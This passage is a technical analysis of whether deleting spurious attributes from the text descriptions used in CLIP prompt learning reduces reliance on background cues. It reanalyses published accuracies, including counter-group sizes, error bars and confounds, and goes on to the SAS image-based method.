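Their simplest case has two core features and one training example. The true rule is $y=2z_1+2z_2$ and the spurious feature is $s=z_1+\alpha z_2$. The training example has $z=(1,0)$, so $s=1$ and $y=2$, and it contains no information about $z_2$. The core model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and ignores $z_2$. The full model can fit the example more cheaply, with a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$, because $1^2+1^2$ is less than $2^2$. Substituting for $s$ shows what it predicts:

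$$\hat y=z_1+s=2z_1+\alpha z_2$$

By using the spurious feature, the full model in effect gives a weight of $\alpha$ to $z_2$, which did not vary in the training data. Removing the spurious feature raises the error if $\alpha$ is close to the true weight of 2, and lowers it if $\alpha$ is negative or above 4, because using that weight is then worse than ignoring $z_2$.

With more features, the same model can guess well in one direction and badly in another. Khani and Liang's general result covers this. Let $\Pi$ be the matrix that projects onto the directions present in the training examples, and let $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ describe how the features vary in a group of test examples. With $M=(I-\Pi)\Sigma(I-\Pi)$, which keeps only the variation that training never showed, and $w$ for the full model's weight on $s$, their condition is equivalent to saying that removal raises the group's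 error exactly when

$$w^2\,\beta^{*\top}M\beta^{*}<2w\,\beta^{*\top}M\theta^{*}$$

Since $\Sigma$ differs between groups, removing a cue can help some groups and harm others. The correlation between the cue and the target is not enough to predict whether removal will help, because Khani and Liang show that removal can raise the error even if the two are independent in both the training and test data.

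Similar patterns appeared in small neural networks trained on 1,000 labelled images. In Double-MNIST, each image shows two handwritten digits side by side. The network has to name the first digit, and the second digit matches it about 90% of the time. The other task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The network judges whether someone is wearing lipstick, and earrings are the cue. The results are averages over 50 runs.

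| Group | Share of images | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST, all | 100% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Digits agree | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Digits conflict | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% |
| CelebA, all | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |

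The pattern resembles a milder version of the bicycle example, with accuracy falling where the cue agrees with the category and rising where it conflicts. In CelebA, the absence of a cue can also matter. For people without earrings, removal raised accuracy by 5.6 points if they wore lipstick and lowered it by 3.4 points if they did not. Weighted by size, the two groups' combined accuracy went from 83.3% to 83.1%. Tian and colleagues built their counter group by taking each category's photographs and discarding those with its usual cue. A CelebA counter group built this way would contain the lipstick wearers without earrings and show the gain.

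The difference between Khani and Liang's full and core models shrank as they added training data, so effects of this kind should be largest when data are scarce, as in adaptation with a few photographs. They also found that removing one spurious feature can make a model depend more on another. In CelebA, a model with access to both hair colour and earrings correctly classified 37.0% of the people with earrings but no lipstick, and its accuracy on this group fell to 33.3% when hair colour was removed. Deleting "trees" from a description could similarly make a model depend more on "road", if "road" stays in the pool because the judges were unsure about it.

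The comparison with *Black Sheep in the Herd* is loose, because Khani and Liang took the cue away from the model, while Tian and colleagues deleted words and left the trees in the photographs. But both the bicycle example and the regression suggest checking whether accuracy falls where the cue agrees with the category, as it should if the model has stopped using a helpful cue.

### Accuracy on the photographs that still have the cue

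Tian and colleagues report accuracy for the whole test set and for the counter group, but not for the cue-bearing images that make up the rest. If the counter group's share of the test set is *q*, its accuracy *C* and the accuracy on the whole set *A*, then the accuracy *B* on cue-bearing images follows from $A=qC+(1-q)B$:

$$B=\frac{A-qC}{1-q}$$

Writing $\Delta$ for the change after deletion gives

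$$\Delta B=\frac{\Delta A-q\,\Delta C}{1-q}$$

Accuracy on cue-bearing images therefore fell if *q* was larger than the break-even share $\Delta A/\Delta C$, the gain on the whole set divided by the gain on the counter group. Above this share, the counter group's gain alone would have raised overall accuracy by more than $\Delta A$.

The average gains on new categories give a break-even share of 31% for CPL (2.36/7.68) and 21% for ArGue (1.62/7.68). These figures are rough because they treat averages over four datasets as if they came from one dataset.

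The closest published proxy for the counter group's size is the share of images with at least one spurious attribute, which is 47.97% for FGVCAircraft, 52.20% for SUN397, 63.50% for Flowers102 and 42.68% for DTD. If the counter group is all the other images, it makes up 52.03% of FGVCAircraft, well above the break-even shares.

With that counter share, CPL's accuracy on cue-bearing images of new aircraft categories was

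$$\frac{38.85-0.5203\times24.80}{0.4797}\approx54.1\%$$

before the deletion and about 52.2% after it. The change is easier to picture in photographs. FGVCAircraft has 33 or 34 test images of each variant, so the 50 new categories have about 1,667 images. Deletion gained about 57 correct answers in the counter group but only 41 overall, so it must have lost about 15 on the other photographs (the numbers are rounded).

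If the counter group were much smaller, say 20% of the images, accuracy on cue-bearing images would have risen by about 1.5 points instead of falling. If the deletion had made the model depend less on a helpful cue, we would expect accuracy to fall on images with the cue and rise on the others. Gains in both groups could equally mean that the deletion improved the descriptions of the aircraft. The published results would be the same for both patterns.

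### How large the counter group can be

The two accuracies also limit the size of the counter group, because it can't contain more errors than the whole test set. Accuracy on cue-bearing images cannot exceed 100%, so

$$q\le\frac{100-A}{100-C}$$

On the base categories of Flowers102, ArGue before deletion misclassified 1.38% of all photographs and 27.74% of the counter group. The counter group can therefore be at most 5% of the test set. The paper's figure for spurious attributes implies that 36.5% of images lack them. If those images were the counter group, accuracy on the rest would have to be about 114%.

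The table shows the results of both calculations for every dataset. The largest possible share is the lower of the limits before and after deletion. All figures are percentages, with CPL first and ArGue second.

| Dataset and half | Images without spurious attributes | Break-even share (CPL / ArGue) | Largest possible share (CPL / ArGue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGVCAircraft, new | 52.0 | 37.9 / 38.5 | 81.3 / 78.4 |
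| SUN397, new | 47.8 | 48.3 / 23.4 | 44.5 / 45.9 |
| Flowers102, new | 36.5 | 19.2 / 11.1 | 49.9 / 54.2 |
| DTD, new | 57.3 | 26.3 / 14.3 | 66.4 / 55.1 |
| FGVCAircraft, base | 52.0 | 11.0 / 7.5 | 81.6 / 80.7 |
| SUN397, base | 47.8 | 19.4 / 16.5 | 49.6 / 52.1 |
| Flowers102, base | 36.5 | 20.4 / 4.5 | 7.6 / 5.0 |
| DTD, base | 57.3 | 30.0 / 15.7 | 61.4 / 67.3 |

The share of images without spurious attributes exceeds the limit in five of the 16 cases: both methods on the base categories of Flowers102, both on the new categories of SUN397, and ArGue on the new categories of DTD. The excess is two or three points for SUN397 and DTD, and about 30 points for Flowers102.

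These calculations rest on two assumptions. The first is that each accuracy is calculated over all photographs pooled together. Maji and colleagues recommend calculating accuracy for each category and averaging the results. This makes almost no difference for the whole of FGVCAircraft, where the categories are nearly equal in size, but it could matter a lot for a counter group, where a category with one photograph left would count as much as a category with 30. The formula for cue-bearing images would also no longer hold if accuracies were averaged by category.

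The second assumption is that spurious attributes are about as common in each half of the test set as in the whole dataset. A modest difference between the halves could explain the excess for SUN397 and DTD, but the difference would have to be extreme for Flowers102. Even if ArGue classified every photograph with a cue correctly, the limits of 5.0% for base categories and 54.2% for new ones could average 36.5% only if about 64% of the photographs belonged to new categories.

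We can safely conclude that either the counter group was not simply the remaining images, or the published figures contradict each other. Tian and colleagues may have used a strict similarity cut-off that discarded many photographs without a visible cue, or different attribute lists for the two statistics. The same check shows no contradiction in their separate counter-group results for ImageNet, OxfordPets and FGVCAircraft, which come from the experiment that changed the training images.

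If the accuracies pool all photographs, accuracy on cue-bearing images must have risen in two cases. For CPL on the new categories of SUN397, the break-even share of 48.3% is above the largest possible share of 44.5%. The break-even share is also above the largest possible share for CPL on the base categories of Flowers102. Deletion helped photographs with and without the cue in these cases, which the bicycle example does not predict. Better descriptions would explain this more naturally, although the text change may have had several effects at once.

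### How precise the figures are

The size of the counter group also determines how much its accuracy could vary by chance. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021), the original CoOp paper, lists 3,333 test photographs for FGVCAircraft, 2,463 for Flowers102, 19,850 for SUN397 and 1,692 for DTD. *ProCAP* (2026) lists the same numbers for the splits that prompt-learning studies use. If the counter group were 52% of the new aircraft photographs, it would contain about 867 images, and the standard error of CPL's accuracy would be 1.5 points before deletion and 1.6 after.

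If we treat the two accuracies as if they were measured on different photographs, their difference has a standard error of 2.15 points. The 95% interval for the 6.54-point gain is then roughly 2.3 to 10.8 points, which excludes zero. If the counter group were only 10% of the images, or 167 photographs, the interval would be about ±9.6 points and would include zero.

The problem is more serious on the base categories of Flowers102. If the two halves of the test set are similar in size, a group of at most 5% would contain at most about 60 photographs, little more than one for each of the 51 categories. ArGue's gain of 2.42 points on this group would amount to one or two photographs.

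A paired comparison of the two versions, photograph by photograph, would be more precise. Let *b* be the number of photographs that go from wrong to right after deletion and *c* the number that go from right to wrong. The gain is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For the 867 aircraft photographs, $b-c$ is about 57. If 107 answers improved and 50 got worse, the standard error would be 1.4 points instead of 2.15. McNemar's test uses the same counts to check whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would explain if each changed answer were equally likely to have improved or worsened. The test needs only the saved answers of both versions, with no new photographs. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026), an audit of methods that adapt models at test time, uses it on 15 datasets, including all four from the attribute-deletion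 experiment.

The loss on cue-bearing aircraft photographs is much less certain than the gain on the counter group. The estimated loss is 1.9 points, or 15 correct answers out of 800. If 100 answers changed in total, the standard error would be about 1.25 points, and the loss could easily be due to chance. So even if the counter group contained 52% of the images, the deletion may not have changed accuracy on the other photographs.

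Photographs of the same category are also not fully independent, because a change to the description of one aircraft affects the score of every photograph of that aircraft. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for related test items. They equal ordinary standard errors if the items in a cluster are uncorrelated, and count each cluster as a single observation if the items are perfectly correlated. With 867 photographs in 50 categories, even a correlation of 0.1 between photographs of the same category would make the standard error about 1.6 times as large.

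Averaging over three training runs reduces a different error, the variation between runs. In *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026), a new random seed could change the choice of training photographs, the starting prompt, the order of training and the random alterations made to the images. Tian and colleagues mention only the initialisation, so their three runs may have shared the same 16 photographs per category. The runs presumably also shared the same test photographs and list of deleted attributes, so an unusual draw of counter-examples or a doubtful judgement about an attribute would affect all three alike.

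Results for aircraft can vary widely between runs. *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the harmonic mean of base and new accuracy for six combinations of methods, each run three times. On FGVCAircraft, the standard deviation ranged from 0.04 to 1.37 points, and the paper labels the two highest results "seed-fragile". With a standard deviation of 1.37 points, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. CPL's gain of 2.48 points on new aircraft in the whole test set would be only slightly more than twice that, though a harmonic mean may vary differently from accuracy on new categories alone.

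Huang, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) used six runs in *Modular Prompt Learning Improves Vision-Language Models* because they had noticed that base-to-new results vary a lot. Their figures also differ from those in *Black Sheep in the Herd*, by Tian and colleagues, by more than any effect of deletion on the whole test set. On new aircraft categories, a method called PromptSRC scored 29.03% in Huang and Pedapati's paper and 37.87% in Tian's. CoCoOp, which Zhou and colleagues developed from CoOp, scored 33.38% and 23.71%, so it was better than PromptSRC in the first paper and worse in the second. Differences in training settings may be responsible. They would matter less for a comparison within one paper if the versions with and without the spurious attributes used the same settings and training photographs.

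## Whether a gain on unseen categories shows less reliance on a cue

Deleting spurious attributes helped most on new categories, where average accuracy rose by about two points on the whole test set and by 7.68 points on the counter group. Base categories gained much less, partly because a model that already classifies 98% of the base flowers correctly has little room to improve. But the gap remains when we compare the percentage reduction in errors. Deletion cut CPL's errors by 1.6% on base categories and 6.8% on new ones. In the counter group, it cut them by 5.1% on base categories and 14.2% on new ones.

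This is surprising if the benefit comes from unlearning a background cue. The adaptation photographs show only base categories, so anything the model learned from them about trees should affect base categories most. The model may have learned to rely on backgrounds in general, which then causes errors on new categories. But accuracy on a new category also depends on the wording of its description, on what CLIP had learned about it before adaptation, and on how much adaptation disrupted that learning. Deletion could raise accuracy through any of these.

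### The text that describes a new category

The deletion may also have changed the descriptions of new categories, depending on how each method builds those descriptions. If it did, part of the gain may come from better text at test time.

For ArGue, Tian and colleagues had GPT-3 write 15 attributes for each category and kept three. They sorted the 15 into three clusters and took from each cluster the attribute most similar to photographs of the category. Each of the three then gets its own description, and the probability of category *y* is

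$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\cos(f,w_y^{j})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{c}\sum_{j}\exp\big(\cos(f,w_c^{j})/\tau\big)}$$

where $f$ is the image vector and $w_c^{j}$ is the text vector for category *c* with its *j*-th attribute. The formula needs attributes for every candidate category, so new categories must have their own at test time. (The selection step also needs photographs of each category, which the base-to-new protocol does not supply for new ones. The paper's account of the selection makes no exception for them.)

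The exponentials give most of the weight to the best-matching attribute. If "trees" is one of three attributes for the new category "bicycle", it can determine the score of a photograph taken in a forest but add almost nothing to the score of one taken indoors. Deleting "trees" from the description would make the classifier less responsive to trees, but only because someone had edited the text.

CPL instead chooses the words in its prompt for each photograph. Zhang and colleagues first find the training photograph that best matches each of 2,000 vocabulary words, and store that photograph's vector with the word. For any later photograph, CPL looks up the ten closest stored vectors and puts their words in the prompt. A photograph of a new category therefore gets its words through the base-category photographs it resembles. *Black Sheep in the Herd* describes the pool as a set of attributes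 for each category, which does not quite fit this procedure. If *Black Sheep in the Herd* removed "trees" from CPL's vocabulary, the prompts for new-category photographs changed too, because another word moved up into the ten.

A two-by-two design would separate the effect of what the model learned from the effect of what the text contains at test time. The percentages are CPL's published averages for new categories on the whole test set.

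| | Full attributes at test time | Spurious attributes deleted at test time |
|---|---|---|
| **Full attributes in training** | 65.30% | not reported |
| **Spurious attributes deleted in training** | not reported | 67.66% |

The researchers could fill the two empty cells without further training by swapping the test descriptions of the two adapted models. Subtracting the top left cell from the top right gives the effect of the test text alone, and subtracting it from the bottom left gives the effect of training alone. If the two effects do not add up to 2.36 points, the changes interact, perhaps because learned parameters work best with the kind of text they were trained on.

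The closest published result to the top right cell comes from the training-free methods, where deletion lowered accuracy by a little under one point. If deletion affected the adapted models in the same way and the effects were additive, the change in training would have to add a little over three points. This is evidence that the gain does not come from the test text, but it is not strong, because the training-free methods use different descriptions and have no learned parameters.

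### Whether the meaning of the words matters

Editing a description changes its length and phrasing as well as its meaning. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the meaning contributes to accuracy by replacing the GPT-3 descriptions in Menon and Vondrick's method with other text. The table shows average accuracy over eight datasets, without any training.

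| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the standard template (plain CLIP) | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the category | 58.56% |
| A random set of GPT-3 descriptions, the same for every category | 58.16% |
| Random words and characters, such as "foot loud" | 58.57% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of some other category | 55.03% |

Nonsense text did as well as real descriptions. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from averaging over many phrasings, which gives a steadier estimate of what the class name means. In line with this, using only the best-matching description instead of the average lowered accuracy across 11 datasets from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP.

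The last row of the table shows that the words affect CLIP's predictions, since descriptions of the wrong category lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. The results also vary across the datasets that Tian and colleagues later used. On DTD, random text gained nothing over plain CLIP, while real descriptions gained 0.8 points. On FGVCAircraft, random text gained 0.7 points and real descriptions about 2. On Flowers102, random text gained 3.4 points and real descriptions only 1.1.

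Tian and colleagues cite this work as an early sign that attributes can fail, and they blame the spurious ones. But Roth and colleagues measured the failure without training, and in that setting deleting the spurious attributes made Menon and Vondrick's method worse. The spurious attributes are therefore very unlikely to have caused the failure.

More recently, in *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared bare class names with the same names inside a template such as "a photo of a". Over 11 datasets, the template raised average accuracy from 62.12% to 64.00%, but the answers for 4.93% of the photographs went from right to wrong. About 6.8% must therefore have gone from wrong to right, so adding the same phrase to every category name changed whether the answer was correct for nearly 12% of the photographs. On DTD, the template lowered accuracy by 1.48 points,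 about as much as deleting spurious attributes raised ArGue's accuracy on new DTD categories.

The study also found that adaptation does not fully remove this sensitivity. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, accuracy correlated at 0.9 with an image's similarity to the template alone. Fine-tuning with one labelled image per category reduced the correlation to about 0.2. The paper treats the correlation as a bias caused by the template, but there may be another explanation. Images that resemble "a centered satellite photo" may simply be clearer examples, since a similarity that rises equally for all categories cancels out in the softmax. But accuracy still differed noticeably between templates after fine-tuning, and the choice of template is unrelated to spurious attributes.

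The choice of attributes also affects accuracy. In an appendix to the ArGue paper, Tian and colleagues trained with one attribute per category at a time, and accuracy on "industrial buildings" ranged from 85.06% to 90.29% depending on the attribute. They also wrote attributes by hand for ten categories from each dataset. These did better than GPT-3's on nine of 11 datasets, by around two points on satellite images and textures. Deleting attributes by hand is also human editing, so some of its benefit may likewise come from better attributes.

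The experiment lacks a matched control that deletes the same number of core or random attributes. This control would show how much of the gain comes from editing in general. The random deletions would need to be repeated many times, and the deleted attributes should be about as influential as the spurious ones. In the concept bottleneck analysis by Tian and colleagues, the spurious attributes of a mountain bike had an average weight of 74.81%, against 43.02% for all its attributes, so deleting a typical core attribute would be a milder change. Another control, adapted from Roth and colleagues, could replace each spurious attribute with random words to keep the number of descriptions constant.

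If deleting random attributes raised accuracy as much as deleting spurious ones, the meaning of the deleted words would not matter. This seems unlikely for CPL. When Zhang and colleagues cut their vocabulary from 2,000 to 1,500 words, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 66.92% to 65.88%, so a shorter list does not by itself raise accuracy. But deleting any highly weighted attribute might help, whether it is spurious or core.

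### What CLIP already knew

CLIP's original training data probably included most of the new categories. Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, tried to measure how much the accuracy of adaptation methods depends on this earlier exposure. They could not retrain CLIP without certain categories because its training data are not public, so they made it forget those categories instead. Their technique estimates how much each weight matters for the categories to be forgotten and for a set of categories to be kept, then shrinks the weights that matter much more for the categories to be forgotten.

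They did this for seven datasets, one at a time, and then adapted the model to the forgotten categories with one to 16 photographs of each. Averaged over datasets and numbers of photographs, CoOp's accuracy fell from 71.4% with the original CLIP to 15.3% with the altered one. The accuracy of PromptSRC, a prompt-tuning method with added regularisation, fell from 74.7% to 20.1%. The average drop over 13 methods was about 55 points. On datasets they had not tried to erase, the altered model lost about three points or less, so the damage was fairly specific to the targeted datasets.

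The ranking of methods also changed. PromptSRC did slightly worse than LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, with the original CLIP but slightly better with the altered one. The usual benchmark therefore partly measures how well a method uses what CLIP has already learned.

Forgetting a category may differ from never having learned it. To check, Kravets and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet without its dogs, birds or vehicles, and compared them with models that had been trained on every category and then made to forget one of these groups. Most methods did badly in both cases. But the team's own method, SEPRES, reached 34.7% on forgotten birds and only 17.5% on birds that were never in the training data. SEPRES seems to have recovered some knowledge of birds that survived the forgetting. The 55-point drop is therefore a rough estimate of how much the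 methods depend on earlier exposure.

These experiments differ from base-to-new tests because they supplied labelled photographs of the forgotten categories, and they did not include ArGue or CPL. But the accuracy figures for the deletion experiment suggest the same conclusion. On new aircraft categories, unadapted CLIP scores 36.29% and CPL scored 38.85% before the deletion, so unadapted CLIP already reaches most of CPL's accuracy there.

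CLIP's earlier exposure to the new categories cannot produce the gain on its own, because the versions with and without the spurious attributes start from the same CLIP. But because of that exposure, the gain may come from the adapted model losing less of CLIP's original ability to recognize those categories, rather than from learning features that carry over to them, such as wheels. CLIP's association between mountain bikes and trees also dates from its original training, and freezing the encoders preserves it whichever words are in the pool.

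Researchers could repeat the deletion experiment on a CLIP model trained without the new categories, or on categories that did not exist when its training data were collected. If the gain disappeared, it must have depended on existing knowledge of those categories. Removing that knowledge from a trained model would give results that are harder to interpret, because removing what it has learned about mountain bikes may also remove its association between them and trees.

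### Less overfitting to the base categories

Methods that fit the base categories closely often do worse on new ones, as CoOp does. A later method, KgCoOp, penalises learned prompts for differing from hand-written ones. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues over 11 datasets, KgCoOp averaged 80.73% on base categories, two points below CoOp, and 73.60% on new ones, ten points above CoOp. KgCoOp does not target backgrounds, so a large gain on new categories can come from limiting adaptation in general.

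The ArGue paper allows a closer comparison because Tian and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. The table shows their results averaged over the four datasets used in the deletion experiment, along with the result of the deletion.

| Version | Base | New |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 55.47% | 62.34% |
| CoOp | 74.52% | 47.26% |
| With attributes | 74.83% | 63.69% |
| With regularisation | 75.04% | 64.78% |
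| With only 3 of 15 attributes kept | 75.48% | 65.18% |
| With negative prompting | 75.53% | 66.07% |
| With spurious attributes deleted | 75.85% | 67.69% |

The regularisation trains each learned description to resemble its own hand-written version more than any other description. It raised accuracy by 1.09 points on new categories and 0.21 on base ones, while deleting the spurious attributes raised it by 1.62 and 0.32 points. In both cases the gain on new categories was about five times the gain on base ones. Yet the regularisation removed no spurious attributes, and the hand-written descriptions contained any spurious attributes that were in the pool. A much larger gain on new categories than on base ones therefore does not by itself show that a cue has been removed.

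The two steps had different effects on DTD, where regularisation raised accuracy on new categories by only 0.06 points and deletion raised it by 1.44. The ArGue paper also presents regularisation as a way to limit shortcuts, because tuned prompts tend to give backgrounds too much weight. That may be right, but these accuracy figures cannot show whether the model relied less on shortcuts or overfitted less in some other way.

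Negative prompting, which is more directly relevant, trains the model to favour no category when the prompt reads "the background of a" followed by a class name. The "ArGue" figures in the deletion experiment are identical to those of the variant with negative prompting, so the baseline already included training meant to discourage the use of backgrounds. Deletion still added 1.62 points on new categories. Either negative prompting left much of the model's reliance on backgrounds in place, or deletion helped in some other way.

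To test the overfitting explanation, researchers could keep the attribute pool unchanged and strengthen the regularisation, or stop training earlier, until accuracy on base categories matches that of the version without spurious attributes. If accuracy on new categories then matched too, reduced overfitting could explain the gain without any change in reliance on the cue. Researchers could also report accuracy on the 16 training photographs per category. A model that overfits less should do slightly worse on those and better on other photographs of the same categories.

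### Testing the two halves separately

The base-to-new protocol also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. When the model classifies a photograph from a new category, it can choose only among the new categories. If "mountain bike" is a new category and "racing bike" is a base category, the model can't mislabel a mountain bike as a racing bike, even though that is the most similar category.

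Hua, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenworldAUC*, prove that the harmonic mean of base and new accuracy cannot detect this kind of confusion. For any pair of classifiers, one for each half, they can construct a pair that confuses the halves more often but has the same harmonic mean. Measuring accuracy over all categories at once would include such errors, but the result would then depend on how many test photographs come from each half. They propose drawing one base photograph $x_b$ and one new photograph $x_n$ at random and calculating

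$$\Pr\big[x_b\text{ classified correctly},\ x_n\text{ classified correctly},\ r(x_b)>r(x_n)\big]$$

where $r$ is the model's score for how likely a photograph is to belong to the base half, and each photograph is classified among the categories of its own half.

By this measure, CoOp averages 47.59% over 11 datasets and unadapted CLIP averages 47.83%. On FGVCAircraft, none of the 11 methods exceeds 12.71%. The method that Hua and colleagues designed for the measure has the best average, 60.94%. For the new categories, it uses unadapted CLIP with a hand-written prompt, which they chose because training on base categories tends to harm accuracy on new ones.

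Deleting spurious attributes could look better or worse under such a test. Removing "trees" from the descriptions of base categories should make the model less likely to mistake a new category photographed in a forest for a base category, a benefit that the usual protocol cannot detect. But if the authors cleaned only the base categories, "trees" would remain in the descriptions of new categories, and the model could mistake base objects photographed among trees for new categories.

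### What the counter group adds

The gain on new categories was three to five times as large on the counter group as on the whole test set. This counts against explanations that should affect all photographs about equally, such as a steadier average over phrasings, a luckier wording or a shorter list. These might well raise accuracy on new categories, but there is no obvious reason they would help photographs without the usual cue so much more. The counter group's lower starting accuracy isn't enough to explain the difference either, since deletion removed about 14% of the errors there and 5% to 7% on the whole set.

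Overfitting is harder to rule out. A model that has fitted its few training photographs too closely will probably do worst on unusual photographs, and a mountain bike without trees is somewhat unusual. Any regularisation could therefore help the counter group most. Testing the ArGue variants with and without regularisation on the counter group would show whether it does. The adapted model may also be recovering knowledge about unusual photographs that CLIP already had from earlier exposure.

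The explanation from test-time text also predicts that accuracy would rise most on the counter group, even if the learned vectors were exactly the same as before, so that pattern is not evidence against it. In ArGue's formula, the attribute "trees" adds almost nothing to a mountain bike's score when the photograph has no trees. Deleting it barely lowers the score, and replacing it with "wheels" raises the score. When the photograph has trees, the deletion also removes a good match, so the benefit is smaller or even negative. Deleting the attributes only at test time and measuring accuracy on the counter group would show how much of the 7.68 points comes from the change in test-time text.

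## Removing or countering the cue in the training images

As Tian and colleagues acknowledge, deleting "trees" from a description leaves the trees in the training photographs, and a learned prompt or an adapter can still learn to use them. The same problem affects methods such as CoOp, which have no attribute pool to clean. Several research groups have therefore changed the training images or what the model learns from them.

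### Adding pictures of the cue alone

The second method in *Black Sheep in the Herd*, Spurious Attribute Shielding (SAS), turns each spurious attribute that SAP finds for a category into an invented category. For mountain bikes, one invented category would be "trees", with 16 images that show trees and no bicycle. ChatGPT writes five prompts for each attribute, Stable Diffusion generates images from them, and the researchers keep the images most similar to the attribute.

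Training then includes a second classification task, in which the model has to separate each real category from its own invented ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pse}}=-\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_c}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(\phi_I(x),\phi_L(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{J}_c\cup\{c\}}\exp\big(s(\phi_I(x),\phi_L(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\mathcal{J}_c$ is the set of invented categories for category *c*, and $\mathcal{D}_c$ holds the real photographs of *c* and the generated pictures. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{ce}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{pse}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ is about 2. In this task, the bicycle distinguishes photographs of mountain bikes from pictures of trees. Trees are little help because they appear in the pictures and in many of the photographs.

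This does not guarantee that trees will stop raising the score for "mountain bike" relative to "racing bike". Suppose a bicycle adds *a* to the score for "mountain bike", and trees add *b* to that score and *d* to the score for "trees". For a bicycle among trees, "mountain bike" leads "trees" by $a+b-d$. For trees alone, "trees" leads "mountain bike" by $d-b$. The added loss therefore depends on *b* only through $d-b$, and training can reduce it by raising *d* without changing *b*. Trees would then raise the score for "mountain bike" relative to "racing bike" as much as before.

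Tian and colleagues trained three methods on 16 photographs of each category and tested them on the whole test set and on a counter group. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with SAS. TCP is another prompt-tuning method, and OxfordPets contains breeds of cats and dogs.

| Dataset and method | Whole test set | Counter group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, PromptSRC | 72.46 → 73.82 | 63.06 → 68.55 |
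| ImageNet, TCP | 71.54 → 72.81 | 60.17 → 64.50 |
| ImageNet, CPL | 69.08 → 70.15 | 64.75 → 67.98 |
| OxfordPets, PromptSRC | 87.51 → 88.27 | 74.08 → 77.17 |
| OxfordPets, TCP | 89.11 → 89.86 | 72.84 → 76.14 |
| OxfordPets, CPL | 90.32 → 90.12 | 79.91 → 83.45 |
| FGVCAircraft, PromptSRC | 39.72 → 39.54 | 21.35 → 26.43 |
| FGVCAircraft, TCP | 38.30 → 39.23 | 23.61 → 28.44 |
| FGVCAircraft, CPL | 40.43 → 40.64 | 27.65 → 32.12 |

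If the counter group is the 37.5% of ImageNet images without spurious attributes, PromptSRC's accuracy on cue-bearing images fell from about 78.1% to 77.0%. The same calculation gives a loss in all nine comparisons, from about 0.1 to 5.9 points. For PromptSRC on FGVCAircraft and CPL on OxfordPets, accuracy rose on the counter group but fell on the whole test set, so it must have fallen on the remaining photographs, whatever the size of the counter group. The overall losses in these two cases are only about 0.2 points and could be noise. Still, a gain without the cue and a loss with it is what we would expect from a model that has come to depend less on a helpful cue, and the text deletions produced that pattern less consistently.

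SAS trains the model against the attributes that SAP found, and the researchers used the same attributes to select the counter group. The test therefore covers only the cues that SAP listed.

### What the generated images contribute

SAS also gives the model more images, which might help regardless of what the images show. To check this, Tian and colleagues compared SAS with two other ways of adding images, using CoCoOp, PromptSRC and a third method, MaPLe. The table gives average accuracy on new categories over 11 datasets.

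| Training images per category | Accuracy on new categories |
|---|---|
| 16 photographs | 73.07% |
| 32 photographs | 74.34% |
| 16 photographs and 16 generated images of the object | 73.53% |
| 16 photographs and 16 generated images of the cue | 76.36% |

(The paper prints 72.94% in the first row, but its three entries average 73.07%.)

The generated images of the object are a matched control. They show that neither adding images nor using generated ones accounts for most of the gain. The text experiment had no such control.

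The size of the gain is less certain. In the paper's main results, the same three methods average 74.31% on new categories without SAS and 76.21% with it, a gain of 1.9 points instead of 3.3. Compared with that higher baseline, 16 more real photographs would have hardly improved accuracy, which is odd for methods that learn from so few. The two sets of runs may have used different settings.

The control also leaves open whether the invented categories have to show the cue. Pictures of teapots, labelled as teapots, might also help the model recognise mountain bikes. An experiment with the SAP threshold comes close to testing this. With the threshold set so high that SAS had no invented categories, average accuracy on new categories was 74.82%. It was 76.21% with a threshold of zero, which lets in many attributes that appear only by chance, and 77.36% with the usual threshold for each category.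 A poorly chosen list therefore still produced more than half of the gain. But that list included the real cues, so the experiment did not test invented categories without them. The researchers also ran both this experiment and the data control on new categories, not on the counter group.

SAS also worked on a cue with no natural connection to the object. In ColoredMNIST, each handwritten digit has its own background colour in training, and the test images pair digits and colours at random. SAS raised accuracy from 72.47% to 84.70% for CoCoOp, with similar gains for the other two methods. This is better evidence of reduced reliance on the cue than the counter group provides. The random colours make the test digits no harder to read, so they can lower a model's accuracy only if it was using colour.

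### Deleting photographs

A more literal way to remove the cue is to take the photographs that contain it out of the training data. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested this on networks that had already learned a spurious pattern from a small number of examples. The researchers deleted every training example with the pattern and continued training for another 70 epochs (passes through the data), as many as in the original training. They also tried a method that estimates how much a group of examples influenced the network and reverses that influence. On all three datasets, the networks' spurious scores, which measure how strongly they had learned the pattern, stayed about the same.

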